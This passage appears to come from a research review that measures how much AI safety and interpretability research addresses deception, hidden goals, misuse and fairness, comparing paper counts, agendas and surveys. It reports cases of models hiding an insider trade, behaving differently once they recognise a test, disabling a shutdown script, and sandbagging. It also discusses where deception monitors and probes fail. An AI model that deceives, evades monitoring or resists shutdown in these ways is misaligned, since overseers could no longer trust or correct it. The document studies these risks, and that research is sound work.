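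The interpretability label is also very broad. It covers even general research on toy models, so a paper can be in the safety class without addressing a threat. Of all the safety abstracts, 37% describe no harm of any kind. So if one of the 761 papers doesn't address deception, it may not be aimed at preventing any catastrophe.

The count of 28 papers also depends on which labels one adds up. It leaves out the three papers on model organisms, which researchers often build to study deception and hidden goals. Including model organisms, auditing and monitoring raises the count to 62 papers, or 2.8%. Including red-teaming and safeguards as well raises it to 608, or 28%. That is probably far too high as a measure of work on catastrophic risk, since a lot of red-teaming tries to get a chatbot to produce insults or other ordinary harmful text. But some red-teaming tries to get a chatbot to explain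 how to make a weapon, and the count of 28 papers leaves out that work too.

The 28 papers represent misuse worse than any other threat. Only one paper has the biorisk label, but a study of how attackers extract advice on pathogens could easily count as red-teaming, and a filter that blocks such advice could count as a safeguard. Removing hazardous knowledge from a model has no label of its own. The table mostly lists kinds of work rather than threats, so the single biorisk paper doesn't show that almost nobody works on biological misuse.

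Finally, Silva's count excludes some of the likeliest places to find this research. It omits workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. It also omits conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test for deception or dangerous capabilities would naturally go, and "Findings" papers, which language-processing conferences publish outside their main programme.

The labels are therefore good evidence that very few main-track papers have scheming, control or dangerous capabilities as their main topic, even if the model missed half of the relevant papers. They are not enough to show that catastrophic risks are almost absent from peer-reviewed research.

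### A broader definition of safety

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with many of the same conferences but ended up with a very different set of safety papers. They studied whether safety and ethics researchers work together, and found that 83% of collaborations stay within one of the two communities. A broad definition of safety made sense for this purpose because it covered everyone who might belong to the safety community.

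Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. The safety list includes "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test) and "power-seeking", but also "testing" and "validation", which could appear in almost any machine learning paper. In a trial on hand-labelled papers, the keywords matched 91% of safety papers but also 41% of unrelated ones. They therefore had a language model read the title and abstract of each match, which reduced 11,831 papers to 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

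Two people tested the second filter by checking 120 of the model's decisions, and they agreed on 111. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but this appears to be the raw agreement, since 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925. The kappa would be lower, though the filter probably still works well.

Silva compared the two classifications on the 4,317 papers that could be matched by title. They agree well on ethics: Silva also classes 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics. Of their 1,882 matched safety papers, Silva classes only 27.3% as safety, and puts 31.0% under reliability, 32.1% under general machine learning and 9.6% under ethics.

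The disagreement over the reliability papers comes from a deliberate difference in definition. Roytburg and Miller count robustness as safety, while Silva counts it as safety only for language models and agents, and puts the robustness of narrower systems under reliability. The disagreement over the papers under general machine learning is harder to explain. Silva says these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to be cautious about actions it has little data on. This is plausible for many of them, but Silva reports no human check of these papers, and one model or the other may have misclassified some.

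The definition of interpretability changes just as much. The same comparison has a separate category for explainability, with 344 matched papers. Of these, 19.2% are in Silva's safety class, 44.5% are under reliability, 18.3% under ethics and 18.0% under general machine learning. The 761 papers therefore leave out a large part of interpretability research. Including the rest could lower the share of interpretability papers that address deception even if the number of deception papers stayed the same, since explanations of narrow models are unlikely to be about deception.

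The word "deception" covers different things in different codebooks. Roytburg and Miller group their safety keywords by theme, and their group for deception and evasion of oversight contains "sandbagging" and "strategic manipulation" along with "truthfulness", "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection". They don't report how many papers matched each group, but a count for this one would include research on hallucination and on users who trick a chatbot, neither of which requires the model to mislead anyone in pursuit of a goal.

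Unlike Silva's data, the broader set includes workshop papers that appear in the official proceedings, but neither includes preprints. The broader set also lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, because they were not in the databases yet. In Silva's data, those two conferences account for 43% of all papers from 2025, the year with by far the most safety research.

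### Separate lists of risks and methods

The counts above put methods and problems in one list, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) separated them in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers that mention AI together with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones. After screening 2,783 papers, they kept 383, read them in full, and recorded the risk each addressed and the kind of method it used.

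Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found eight types of risk. The largest group of papers is about noise and outliers, for instance how to train a classifier when some of the training labels are wrong. The smallest is about undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that rewrite their own code, agents that resist correction, and existential risk. They argue from these counts that AI safety is a much wider field than the public debate about extinction suggests, and that it continues older traditions of safety engineering.

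The review's search made this result likely. A search for "robust" and "machine learning" will return a lot of research on noisy data, whatever safety researchers are doing. The review acknowledges that its search did not cover most of the forum posts and preprints that discuss deceptive AI. The search also ended on 1 November 2023, before most of the growth in safety papers. The ranking is good evidence that people who want machine learning to be reliable publish a lot of papers, but weak evidence about the priorities of people who worry about scheming models.

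The review lists mechanistic interpretability as a method, but it also places research on opening up "black-box" models under a risk called "lack of monitoring", the second largest of the eight. That category doesn't help much in showing what interpretability is for. If the risk is that people can't see inside a model, nearly every interpretability paper addresses it by definition, whether the paper is about lying or recognising images.

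The review has no separate category for hidden goals. It puts mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that pursues an objective of its own, under "lack of control enforcement", along with research on training models with human feedback. A high count in that category could therefore come from papers on hidden goals or from papers on making chatbots follow instructions.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's larger 2026 study comes closer to what is needed. It covers 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025, including preprints from laboratories, where much of the research on deception appears. It also sorts papers much more finely, with 56 categories of safety risk and 70 of ways to reduce them. For example, sycophancy and jailbreaking are separate risks, and circuit analysis is a separate method. Each paper can have up to three categories, so a paper on the circuits behind sycophancy can be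 counted under both sycophancy and circuit analysis.

One of the two authors assigned all these categories, and the study acknowledges that nobody compared them with an independent judgement. The kappas it reports are for a different task, scoring how far papers engage with the other field. Lack of interpretability is again listed as a risk, so some interpretability papers may have been assigned no other risk. Someone would have to read those papers to find out what they were trying to detect.

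The study does show that the choice of methods affects which problems turn up. Circuit analysis and most work with sparse autoencoders appear only in the safety papers, while both safety and ethics papers use attribution maps and similar explanations of single decisions. Someone who counts only mechanistic interpretability will find little about fairness, partly because fairness researchers use other tools. Including attribution would add many more papers about bias and make deception look rarer.

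Most of the published percentages cover both fields together. Among the 3,373 papers that engage little with the other field, 18.6% propose transparency, explainability or interpretability as a remedy, compared with 20.2% for robustness and 10.1% for reward modelling. The 18.6% confirms that interpretability is one of the more popular remedies, but it can't be compared with Silva's 34.9% because it includes explanations for people affected by automated decisions as well as research on the internals of language models.

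### Three AI companies, 2022 to 2024

Company research may differ from conference research, since companies have access to the largest models and publish much of their work on their own websites. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The count was meant to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for work that the companies would do anyway.

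The researchers searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, and found 80 papers relevant to building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They read each paper's title and abstract, assigned it to the single best category, and used a language model to check their choices.

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
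| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Control | 0 | 0% |

Interpretability is again one of the largest categories and deception one of the smallest. Honest AI and model organisms together have four papers, or 5%. In Silva's count, the categories for scheming and deception and for model organisms together make up 0.8% of safety papers. Four papers are too few to show that companies care more about deception than academics do. The company count also includes preprints, which may account for the difference.

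"Honest AI" is also a broader category than strategic deception. Delaney and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader, hid an insider trade from its manager. They also include in the category chatbots that agree with a user's opinions or repeat popular misconceptions to users who seem less educated, so one of the three papers could be about flattery.

To explain mechanistic interpretability, Delaney and colleagues describe a study by Templeton and colleagues, who found features in an Anthropic model for unsafe code, bias, deception and power-seeking, and changed the model's behaviour by turning features up or down. The study bears on at least three other categories in the table, but this overlap is again lost because each paper gets a single best-fit label. It is debatable whether the study should count towards deception, because finding a feature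 that represents the concept of deception is different from detecting when a model is lying. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had only shown their approach to be plausibly useful for safety.

A single company or a single error can also strongly affect small counts like this one. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, roughly two thirds of them, so the 24% may reflect Anthropic's history more than what AI companies in general find worth studying. The first version of the study left out some relevant papers because of a fault in its code. The corrected version still gives the number of interpretability papers as 17 in one place and 19 in another. Out of 80 papers, a difference of two is 2.5 percentage points, almost as much as the share of the whole category for honest AI.

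The table covers a period that ended before most of the safety papers in Silva's count appeared, so it is a poor guide to what the companies publish now. Its zero for control is especially likely to be out of date, because Delaney and colleagues described control as a new approach that academics and civil society were exploring. They also expected companies to keep some research private, which would make the published share misleading even for the years the table covers.

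### The missing cross-tabulation

None of these studies reports how many interpretability papers address each safety problem. There doesn't seem to be a published count of this kind for workshop papers either, although a little-known one could exist. Until someone produces such a count, any percentage for the share of interpretability research on deception is a guess, even one based on Silva's 14 papers.

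Silva comes closest, reporting how many safety papers mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups. Only 2% of interpretability papers do, compared with 22% of red-teaming papers and 46% of auditing papers. This suggests that interpretability papers in the safety class have little to do with present-day harm, but the classification rules made a low figure likely because they count explanations meant for affected people as ethics, which excludes papers that would have raised the figure. The other 98% of interpretability papers may or may not be about catastrophes, since a mention of catastrophic risk alone doesn't count as harm to people.

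Most of the information for a better table already exists. Silva's codebook has a field for "internal analysis" as a method and allows each paper a secondary label. Combining the two would show how many papers analyse a model's internals and have deception as a primary or secondary topic. The coded data are due for release once the paper is accepted. This count would still miss some papers, because the labels come from abstracts and the secondary label is optional, but it would be much more informative than 14 out of 2,182.

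Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their annotations, so anyone can count how often an interpretability method appears with each risk in their 1,780 safety papers. This count would include preprints, which Silva's data don't. It would also show how many interpretability papers are listed with lack of interpretability as their only risk. If most are, the annotations will be little help in studying deception, and someone will have to read the papers.

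## What do research agendas and open-problem lists ask for?

Research agendas and open-problem lists describe what researchers want to do next and where they think knowledge is missing, whereas papers report finished work. A team may want to detect deception for years before it has a result worth publishing, so a problem that few papers address could still be a priority. But these documents are poor evidence of how much work a problem gets, because listing it takes little effort and nobody has to follow it up. A problem's absence is also hard to interpret, since the authors may think that methods other than interpretability suit it better or that no one can make progress on it yet.

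The documents also share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) combined the views of 29 researchers for Schmidt Sciences, a funder. One of them, Neel Nanda, also co-wrote the paper on deception detectors by Smith and colleagues. He then presented his Google DeepMind team's new agenda in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). Two others, Stella Biderman and Mor Geva, contributed to the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues.

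### Problems of method and problems of application

Sharkey and colleagues separate problems with interpretability tools from problems in applying them, and add a short part on policy and the sociology of the field. The part on tools takes up about 17 pages and the part on applications 9. So they mostly ask for better interpretability in general, not for work on a particular danger.

"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" describes reverse engineering as splitting a network into parts, guessing what each part does and testing the guess. All three steps have problems. Single neurons are not natural parts to split a network into, and sparse autoencoders, which are used instead, are imperfect. The tests can also mislead. One study the paper cites found that a circuit may match a model's average behaviour on a task but describe individual examples badly. That is a serious weakness for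 detecting deception, which may happen in one conversation out of thousands.

A paper that fixed one of these problems would probably not mention a threat, so a labeller would be right to record none. Whether the paper helped with deception would depend on how other researchers later used the improved tool.

Applications of interpretability need very different amounts of understanding. Researchers might need to understand only a few components on a narrow range of inputs to monitor a model for one kind of behaviour, but they would need to understand the whole model on every input to guarantee that it never misbehaves.

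Sharkey and colleagues put deception first among the applications of interpretability. They worry that tests of a model's behaviour will miss a model that deceives its users or deliberately underperforms. They think interpretability has a comparative advantage here, because most other machine learning research already tries to control behaviour and almost none of it tries to understand how models reason. By that argument, steering a chatbot's tone or refusals is a poor use of the field's particular skills. They still include steering, editing stored facts, and unlearning (removing knowledge or abilities from a trained model) among the applications.

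They set a fairly low standard for a useful deception monitor. A feature may fire because the model is deceiving someone or only because it is reading about deception, for example in a novel about a con artist. Telling these apart may be hard, but they point out that a tool that flags both would still catch the real cases. It would also raise false alarms, and the number could be very high for a model that reads a lot of fiction. They concede that nobody has a good way to check whether a set of features covers every worrying pattern of reasoning.

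Another proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, would flag a model that acts for unusual reasons, even if no one can identify them. This could help detect hidden goals, since researchers wouldn't have to guess the goal beforehand. But they would have to know what counts as a single mechanism inside the network, and sparse autoencoders identify active features rather than active mechanisms.

Hidden goals otherwise come up mainly in discussions of prediction. If researchers understood the mechanisms that determine a model's plans, they could predict what it would do in untested situations. The most demanding version of this idea is to show that no mechanism in the model would make it deliberately misbehave. A weaker version, which Sharkey and colleagues consider more feasible, is to list all of a model's components and confirm that none concerns bioweapons. This approach, called "enumerative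 safety", would address misuse more than deception. Sharkey and colleagues also want interpretability to improve the unlearning of hazardous knowledge, but they report that methods that only alter a model's activations have not yet produced competitive results.

Superhuman systems appear under the heading of "microscope AI", in which scientists train a network on a large body of data and then inspect it to learn what it has discovered. The purpose is to learn about the world, not to check whether a superhuman system's advice is safe to follow. The same tools might do both, but a chess program has no reason to mislead the people who study it, so learning from one would not show that anyone could verify a plan from a model that had such a reason.

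In the policy part, Sharkey and colleagues suggest using interpretability to test the threat models, for instance by looking for evidence on whether training produces systems with objectives of their own. A clear negative result would give funders reason to worry less. None of the codebooks behind the published counts has a category for such work.

The list also gives some attention to fairness and factuality, including detecting bias that a model has learned from accidental correlations, predicting when a model will hallucinate, and supporting Europeans' legal right to an explanation of automated decisions. It warns that a representation of fairness may be hard to find inside a model, because what is fair depends on the definition and on where the model is used.

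Sharkey and colleagues admit that interpretability has so far produced few tools that make the most advanced systems safer in practice. The Singapore report expressed a similar doubt about the field's practical value. Sharkey and colleagues propose comparing interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives in every safety application. They don't insist that interpretability win each comparison, since a method that comes close may soon improve. They set no threshold for success against deception or any other threat.

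### Six research orientations

Barez and colleagues also organise most of their open problems around the quality of the knowledge that interpretability produces. Their seven headings cover when mechanistic understanding is necessary, evaluation, incompleteness and scale, the connection to alignment, whether interpretations are true, the fidelity of proxies, and transfer to models other than transformers (the network design behind most language models). Deception, hidden goals and misuse do not appear in any of the headings.

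Threats are easier to find in their comparison of six research programmes, which they call orientations, where they rate how well each would hold up against a deceptive model.

| Orientation | What its researchers try to do | Robustness to deception | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve concrete safety tasks without complete understanding | Medium | High |
| Ambitious | Understand all of a model's computations | High | Low |
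| Developmental | Explain how abilities and mechanisms form during training | Unknown | Low |
| Across time | Predict and shape a model's behaviour during training | Unknown | Medium |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | Low | High |
| Automated | Have AI systems do the analysis | Low | Medium |

The ratings are the judgement of Barez and colleagues, not measurements. They rate the ambitious orientation "high" for the robustness that complete understanding would provide if anyone achieved it. They say elsewhere that this orientation's results still come mainly from small, controlled settings, so its robustness against a real deceptive model is about as unknown as that of the two orientations they rate "unknown".

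The low rating for introspection is easier to defend, because a model that conceals a goal has the same reason to conceal it when asked. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which models trained to disclose hidden objectives did so accurately, but they conclude that a model's own report can never establish that it has no hidden objective. They recommend treating such reports as hypotheses to test by intervening on the model. For example, if a model reports that a certain feature drove its answer, removing that feature should change the answer.

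Automation is also risky because an AI system that misreads one feature may misread thousands in the same way. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts review a random sample of the explanations, perhaps 5%, along with any that automatic checks flag. A sample of that size can give a good estimate of how often the system is wrong, but it has only a 5% chance of including the explanation of any one concealed mechanism. Otherwise, the automatic checks would have to catch it, and deceptive explanations are the kind most likely to pass those checks.

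Research across time offers a way to prevent some dangers instead of detecting them. For example, developers can filter hazardous biology out of the training data so that the model never learns it, which directly addresses misuse. But filtering doesn't require looking inside the model, so a count that selected papers by interpretability method would leave it out. For threats such as deception, researchers taking this approach hope to find early warnings in a model's internals during training. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence for such warnings is retrospective, meaning that researchers already knew how the training run had ended when they looked for the signs.

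### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Around the start of December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the change and urges other researchers to follow. The team wants AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) to go well, and it wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It also considers AGI within two to five years likely enough to favour research that would help by then.

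Disappointing results were a major reason for the decision. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the researchers could not tell how much a better score mattered. They learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, they had expected probes built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things that no one was looking for, but it decided that the technique did not justify the amount of research going into it.

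Newer models show signs of scheming and of recognising when someone is testing them, so researchers can now study behaviour that was hypothetical a few years ago. Much of it involves long chains of reasoning and tool use, where most existing interpretability techniques work poorly.

Google DeepMind now wants a project to have a "North Star", a goal that would help make future AI safe, and a "proxy task", a test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good only if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal. Researchers may start from curiosity, but the team advises them to limit this exploration to a fixed time, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that would show whether their insight is real.

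The table below matches some of the proposed tasks to the threats they would help address. The tasks come from the team, but most of the matches are interpretations.

| Goal for future models | Test on today's models | Threat it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hidden goals | Train a goal into a model and have researchers who don't know it try to find it | Hidden goals |
| Detect deception | Catch models lying in natural settings, such as when a user asks whether they faked a test | Strategic deception |
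| Stop models acting differently under test | Suppress a behaviour that depends on the model noticing the test | Strategic deception |
| Tell misalignment from confusion | Find a small change to the prompt that stops the apparent misbehaviour | Strategic deception, hidden goals |
| Control what a model learns from flawed data | Train on data in which every example contains a misleading cue, and keep the model from learning the cue | Hidden goals, indirectly |
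| Extract knowledge that a model withholds | Get harmful information out of a model trained to refuse | Strategic deception, misuse |

The team's favourite example is the third task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving in alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers at Anthropic used a simple steering vector to suppress that recognition, and some of the misbehaviour returned. They did this without understanding much about how the model recognised the tests.

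The team acknowledges that its proxies have weaknesses. For example, a lie detector that only detected when a model wrote "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. The second task has a more basic problem because, as Smith and colleagues describe, it lacks confirmed examples. Google DeepMind says it would be reasonable not to study lie detection at all until better examples exist. An absence of papers on strategic deception could therefore reflect a deliberate decision to wait.

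A companion list of research directions includes among its aims investigating a model after it has done something alarming, such as inserting a security flaw into monitoring code, to establish whether it was scheming or confused. A company would need strong evidence of scheming before it took drastic and expensive action, and would need to avoid a panic if the model was only confused. Google DeepMind describes this aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", meaning that researchers gather evidence about one incident and don't try to prove that the model is safe in general.

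This is much more tractable, but it leaves out an important case. According to a footnote, the approach does not solve the problem of a model that seems aligned but could be deceiving everyone. Such an investigation starts from a suspicious act, which a sufficiently careful schemer would not commit.

Monitoring addresses some of the remaining risks. The companion list includes a call for better probes to detect deception, scheming and sabotage while a model runs. Probes take little compute because they reuse computation the model has already done, so a company could run one on every conversation and save checks that need more compute for the cases it flags. The same reasoning applies to misuse, where Google DeepMind reports that probes already work well on frontier models. Google DeepMind also hopes that methods based on a model's internals will detect or prevent deliberate underperformance,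 which could lead a company to underestimate a model's abilities and use safeguards that are too weak.

The agenda offers less for systems whose reasoning people can't follow. Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, and the companion list describes the study of this process as "extremely neglected". Most tools explain a single pass through the network, in which a model with about 50 layers can perform about 100 steps in sequence. The same model can perform about 100,000 steps over 1,000 tokens of written reasoning. Future models may also reason in vectors instead of words, which worries the UK AI Security Institute too. Google DeepMind would like tools that translate such reasoning into language, but it doubts that today's experimental models are similar enough to future ones for much useful work.

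A footnote in the main agenda sketches a stand-in test for superhuman cognition. Researchers could let only a weaker model read a current model's outputs and not read them themselves. They would then be in roughly the position of people trying to interpret a system whose outputs they can't evaluate. The test would imitate only that human limitation and not superhuman cognition itself, because the current model would still be reasoning with ideas that people already know.

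The pragmatic shift will also make the field harder to measure. The team advises researchers to try the simplest method first, including changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. These methods were enough when the team investigated why one of Google's models had disabled a shutdown script, and it never examined the model's internals. A count that selects papers by interpretability method would miss that study, though an interpretability team did it and it concerns a catastrophic risk. If other teams follow this advice, the share of interpretability papers on deception could fall even as interpretability researchers spend more time on it.

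Another complication is that the Google DeepMind team thinks most safety-relevant interpretability research matters for its methods, not for what it reveals about a particular model. For example, one project studied hallucination and found features that indicate whether a model recognises a person or place. The team considers the project more valuable for showing that researchers can discover unexpected things with autoencoders than for what it revealed about hallucination. On this view, a factuality paper can contribute to work on hidden goals. That is plausible in some cases, but one could say the same of almost any paper, and the claim is useful only once someone has used the method on a hidden goal.

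### The ambitious programme

Supporters of ambitious interpretability want to understand all of a model's computations. Their central argument is that understanding only part of a model, however well, can't rule out a dangerous goal in the rest.

Some reasons for wanting to understand models deeply fall outside the field's usual list of threats. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that working out what models are thinking seems to be "a task of overriding importance", partly because people can't otherwise judge whether AI systems are sentient and deserve rights.

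Barez and colleagues summarise a version of the programme that Gao set out in 2025. It has two main measures of progress. The first is whether a written explanation of a feature is accurate enough for a person or another model to use it to predict when the feature fires. The second is whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Researchers test this by disabling the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears, and by disabling everything outside it to see whether the behaviour continues without getting worse.

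Current methods do badly on strict versions of these tests. Gao proposes starting with looser versions, improving the methods until they pass, and then tightening the requirements. This definition of progress doesn't refer to any threat. A paper explaining how a small model matches brackets in computer code could advance the programme considerably, but it would be counted as addressing no safety problem.

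Some researchers hope to train models that are easier to understand from the start, for instance by forcing most of a network's connection weights to be zero. Barez and colleagues are unsure whether this approach will ever produce complete understanding. Google DeepMind sees no sign that it will become efficient enough for the most advanced models.

The DeepMind team has other objections to the ambitious programme. Sparse autoencoders leave out part of what a model computes, and this error shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one component of a network, others may take over its work, making the disabled component look unimportant. The team thinks an additional researcher would probably do more good on practical tasks, and that people should judge ambitious work by its results on such tasks too. It doesn't want ambitious research to stop, and it accepts that more time and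 investment could prove it wrong.

The real conflict between the two programmes is over this last demand. Suppose a method explains 80% of a model's behaviour and an improved version explains 90%. A supporter of the ambitious programme would call that progress. A pragmatist would ask what the improvement lets anyone do, and for finding a hidden goal the answer may be nothing, if the goal is in the unexplained 10%. But the example also counts against the pragmatist's test. If most of the benefit arrives only when understanding is nearly complete, practical tasks will show little improvement before then, and a funder who relied on them would abandon the ambitious programme even if it was going to succeed.

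Neither programme can yet show that a well-behaved model has no hidden goal. DeepMind's team has set that problem aside for easier ones, which some critics consider a retreat from the hardest problems. The ambitious programme still aims to solve it but cannot yet meet its own strict tests. For now it works mostly on small models, which are unlikely to have hidden goals.

### Stated priorities and actual staff

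Staff estimates in the 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety give some idea of whether researchers work on what the agendas emphasise. They suggest that most researchers build and refine tools. Reverse engineering and sparse coding, if nobody is counted under both, together have between 3 and 30 times as many people as lie and deception detectors, the agenda most directly about deception.

That fits the emphasis on methods in Sharkey and colleagues' list better than their claim that detecting unsafe reasoning is interpretability's comparative advantage. It also lends some support to the DeepMind team's complaint about investment in sparse autoencoders, since the review lists as many papers on sparse coding as on reverse engineering and lie detectors combined.

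These numbers are rough, and the figure for lie detectors leaves out people who work on deception under another heading, such as pragmatic interpretability. The gap is probably smaller than in the staff figures, but it would disappear only if many deception researchers were counted under other headings.

### Threats, tests and other aims in each document

Strategic deception is prominent in all four main documents, and superhuman cognition is marginal in all of them. Fairness is almost absent outside the list by Sharkey and colleagues, while factuality appears in every document, often as a convenient test case for a method. The ratings in the table are this report's interpretation and do not appear in the documents themselves, so another reader might fill in some cells differently.

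| Document | Deception | Hidden goals | Superhuman cognition | Catastrophic misuse | Test of success | Fairness or factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues, open problems | Yes, as a leading application | Yes, mainly under prediction | Only as a source of scientific knowledge | Yes, through unlearning and enumerative safety | Comparison with other methods, but no threshold | Both |
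| Barez and colleagues, six orientations | Yes, with a rating for each orientation | Yes, through audits and self-reports | In passing | Yes, through filtering of training data | Different measures for each orientation | Factuality, through editing of stored facts |
| Google DeepMind, main agenda | Yes | Yes | In a footnote | In passing | Yes, a proxy task for each project | Factuality, as an example |
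| Google DeepMind, companion list | Yes | Yes, through extraction of secrets | Partly, through reasoning in vectors | Yes, through probes | For some directions only | Factuality, through hallucination probes |

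## How much interpretability work concerns fairness, factuality and behaviour control?

Unlike the conference counts, several surveys group interpretability papers by purpose. In these surveys, nearly all the safety research concerns fairness, factuality and behaviour control, while strategic deception and hidden goals hardly appear. The surveys can't give a percentage for the whole field, because their authors chose which papers to cite. But they show which problems interpretability researchers work on most and what their experiments involve.

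### Tallies from three surveys

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, list over 200 papers that use mechanistic interpretability to improve language models. They searched for method terms such as "sparse autoencoder" and "circuit", so a paper did not have to mention safety to be included. They grouped the papers by application. The counts below are this report's own tally of the papers they chose to cite in this one survey, and a few papers may appear under two headings.

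| Application | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge management (such as editing stored facts) | 41 | 17.6% |
| Efficient inference (making models cheaper to run) | 38 | 16.3% |
| Logic and reasoning | 37 | 15.9% |
| Safety and reliability | 35 | 15.0% |
| Efficient training | 27 | 11.6% |
| Multilingualism | 21 | 9.0% |
| Persona and role | 19 | 8.2% |
| Fairness and bias | 15 | 6.4% |
| **Total** | **233** | **100%** |

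Fairness, safety and reliability, persona, and knowledge management together have 110 entries, or 47%. The other 123 are about making models better at reasoning, better at languages or more efficient, so much of this research has no safety purpose. Efficiency alone has more than four times as many entries as fairness, so if interpretability research neglects deception, it is not mainly in favour of fairness.

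The headings also cover more than their names suggest. At least 5 of the 15 fairness entries study biases such as favouring an answer because of its position in a list, not how a model treats groups of people. Under safety and reliability, Zhang and colleagues describe 24 works in some detail. By this report's count, 16 of these concern harmful output or refusal, 4 concern hallucination or truthfulness, and 4 concern getting models to follow instructions.

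The survey has no heading for deception or hidden goals, but this is weaker evidence of neglect than it may seem, because the survey is organised around changing models. All 35 safety entries are tagged with the method used to change a model, so a paper that only tried to detect lying would fit badly. Some relevant work also appears under other headings. Zhang and colleagues list a steering paper by Rimsky and colleagues under "persona and role" and describe it as reducing sycophancy and hallucination. In that paper, Rimsky and colleagues also steered a model's stated desire for survival and its willingness to coordinate with other AI systems against humans.

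Two other surveys break down the safety work in more detail. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, cover nearly 70 works and match 30 of them to a specific problem when discussing methods that alter a model's internals. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, review more than 130 papers on steering and related methods, though their coverage is complete only up to August 2024. They count the experiments on each concept that at least five papers tried to control. The grouping into rows was done for this report.

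| Problem | Lee and colleagues (works) | Wehner and colleagues (experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour control (harmful output, refusal, tone) | 15 (50%) | 51 (60%) |
| Factuality | 8 (27%) | 18 (21%) |
| Fairness | 6 (20%) | 11 (13%) |
| Privacy | 1 (3%) | 5 (6%) |
| **Total** | **30** | **85** |

Behaviour control is the largest group in both columns, and fairness is a much smaller group than factuality. The two columns agree fairly well, but they share many papers, so the second adds less evidence than an independent count would.

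Lee and colleagues limited their survey to hallucination, jailbreaks and harmful output, bias, and privacy, on the grounds that interpretability researchers commonly study these. This is a sensible way to organise a survey, but it means that neither column could have contained much work on deception. Their closing list of understudied risks is more informative. It includes insecure code, excessive refusal and poor performance on unfamiliar inputs, but not deception or hidden goals.

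The row for behaviour control may include some work on catastrophic misuse. Lee and colleagues deliberately ignore whether a user means harm, so they would put a method that stops a model from explaining how to culture a pathogen in the same category as one that stops it from swearing. The table doesn't show how many of the 15 works tested anything dangerous.

### A survey with a heading for deception

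*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) gives deception its own heading, alongside harmful output, factuality and the diversity of human values. The deception section cites only three works on specific techniques. In the first, Azaria and Mitchell train classifiers to recognise when a model is producing a false statement. The second investigates whether models represent the fact that someone is testing them, and the third looks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model.

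All three could contribute to detecting deception, but Naseem doesn't describe any of them as catching a model misleading someone for a purpose of its own. Azaria and Mitchell's paper is about factuality by the definitions used here, and Lee and colleagues cite it among classifiers for hallucination, jailbreaks and bias. The same paper can therefore count as deception research in one survey and as factuality research in another.

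### Finding and removing a bias

Suppose a model completes "The nurse said that" with "she" far more often than "he". To find out which part of the model causes this, researchers run it on that sentence and on a matched sentence about a man, and record the activations both times. They then run the first sentence again, but replace one component's activations with those from the second sentence. If the preference for "she" shrinks, that component carries some of the bias. Researchers repeat this for each component to map where the bias is.

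In 2020, Vig and colleagues traced gender bias in GPT-2 to particular parts of the model, and Zhang and colleagues treat that study as the template for later work. Once researchers have found the parts responsible for a bias, they can replace the biased activations each time the model runs, or retrain only those parts. In 2023, Chintam and colleagues traced much of the gender bias in a model to particular attention heads in its later layers (attention heads move information between words). They reduced the bias by retraining only those heads.

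More recent work suggests that gender may have been an unusually easy case. In 2025, Ahsan and colleagues applied the same kind of test to several language models in a healthcare setting and found that information about a patient's race was scattered across the early and middle layers, more widely than information about gender. A repair that depends on finding a few responsible components will work less well on a bias that is spread out like this.

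### Detecting hallucination and editing facts

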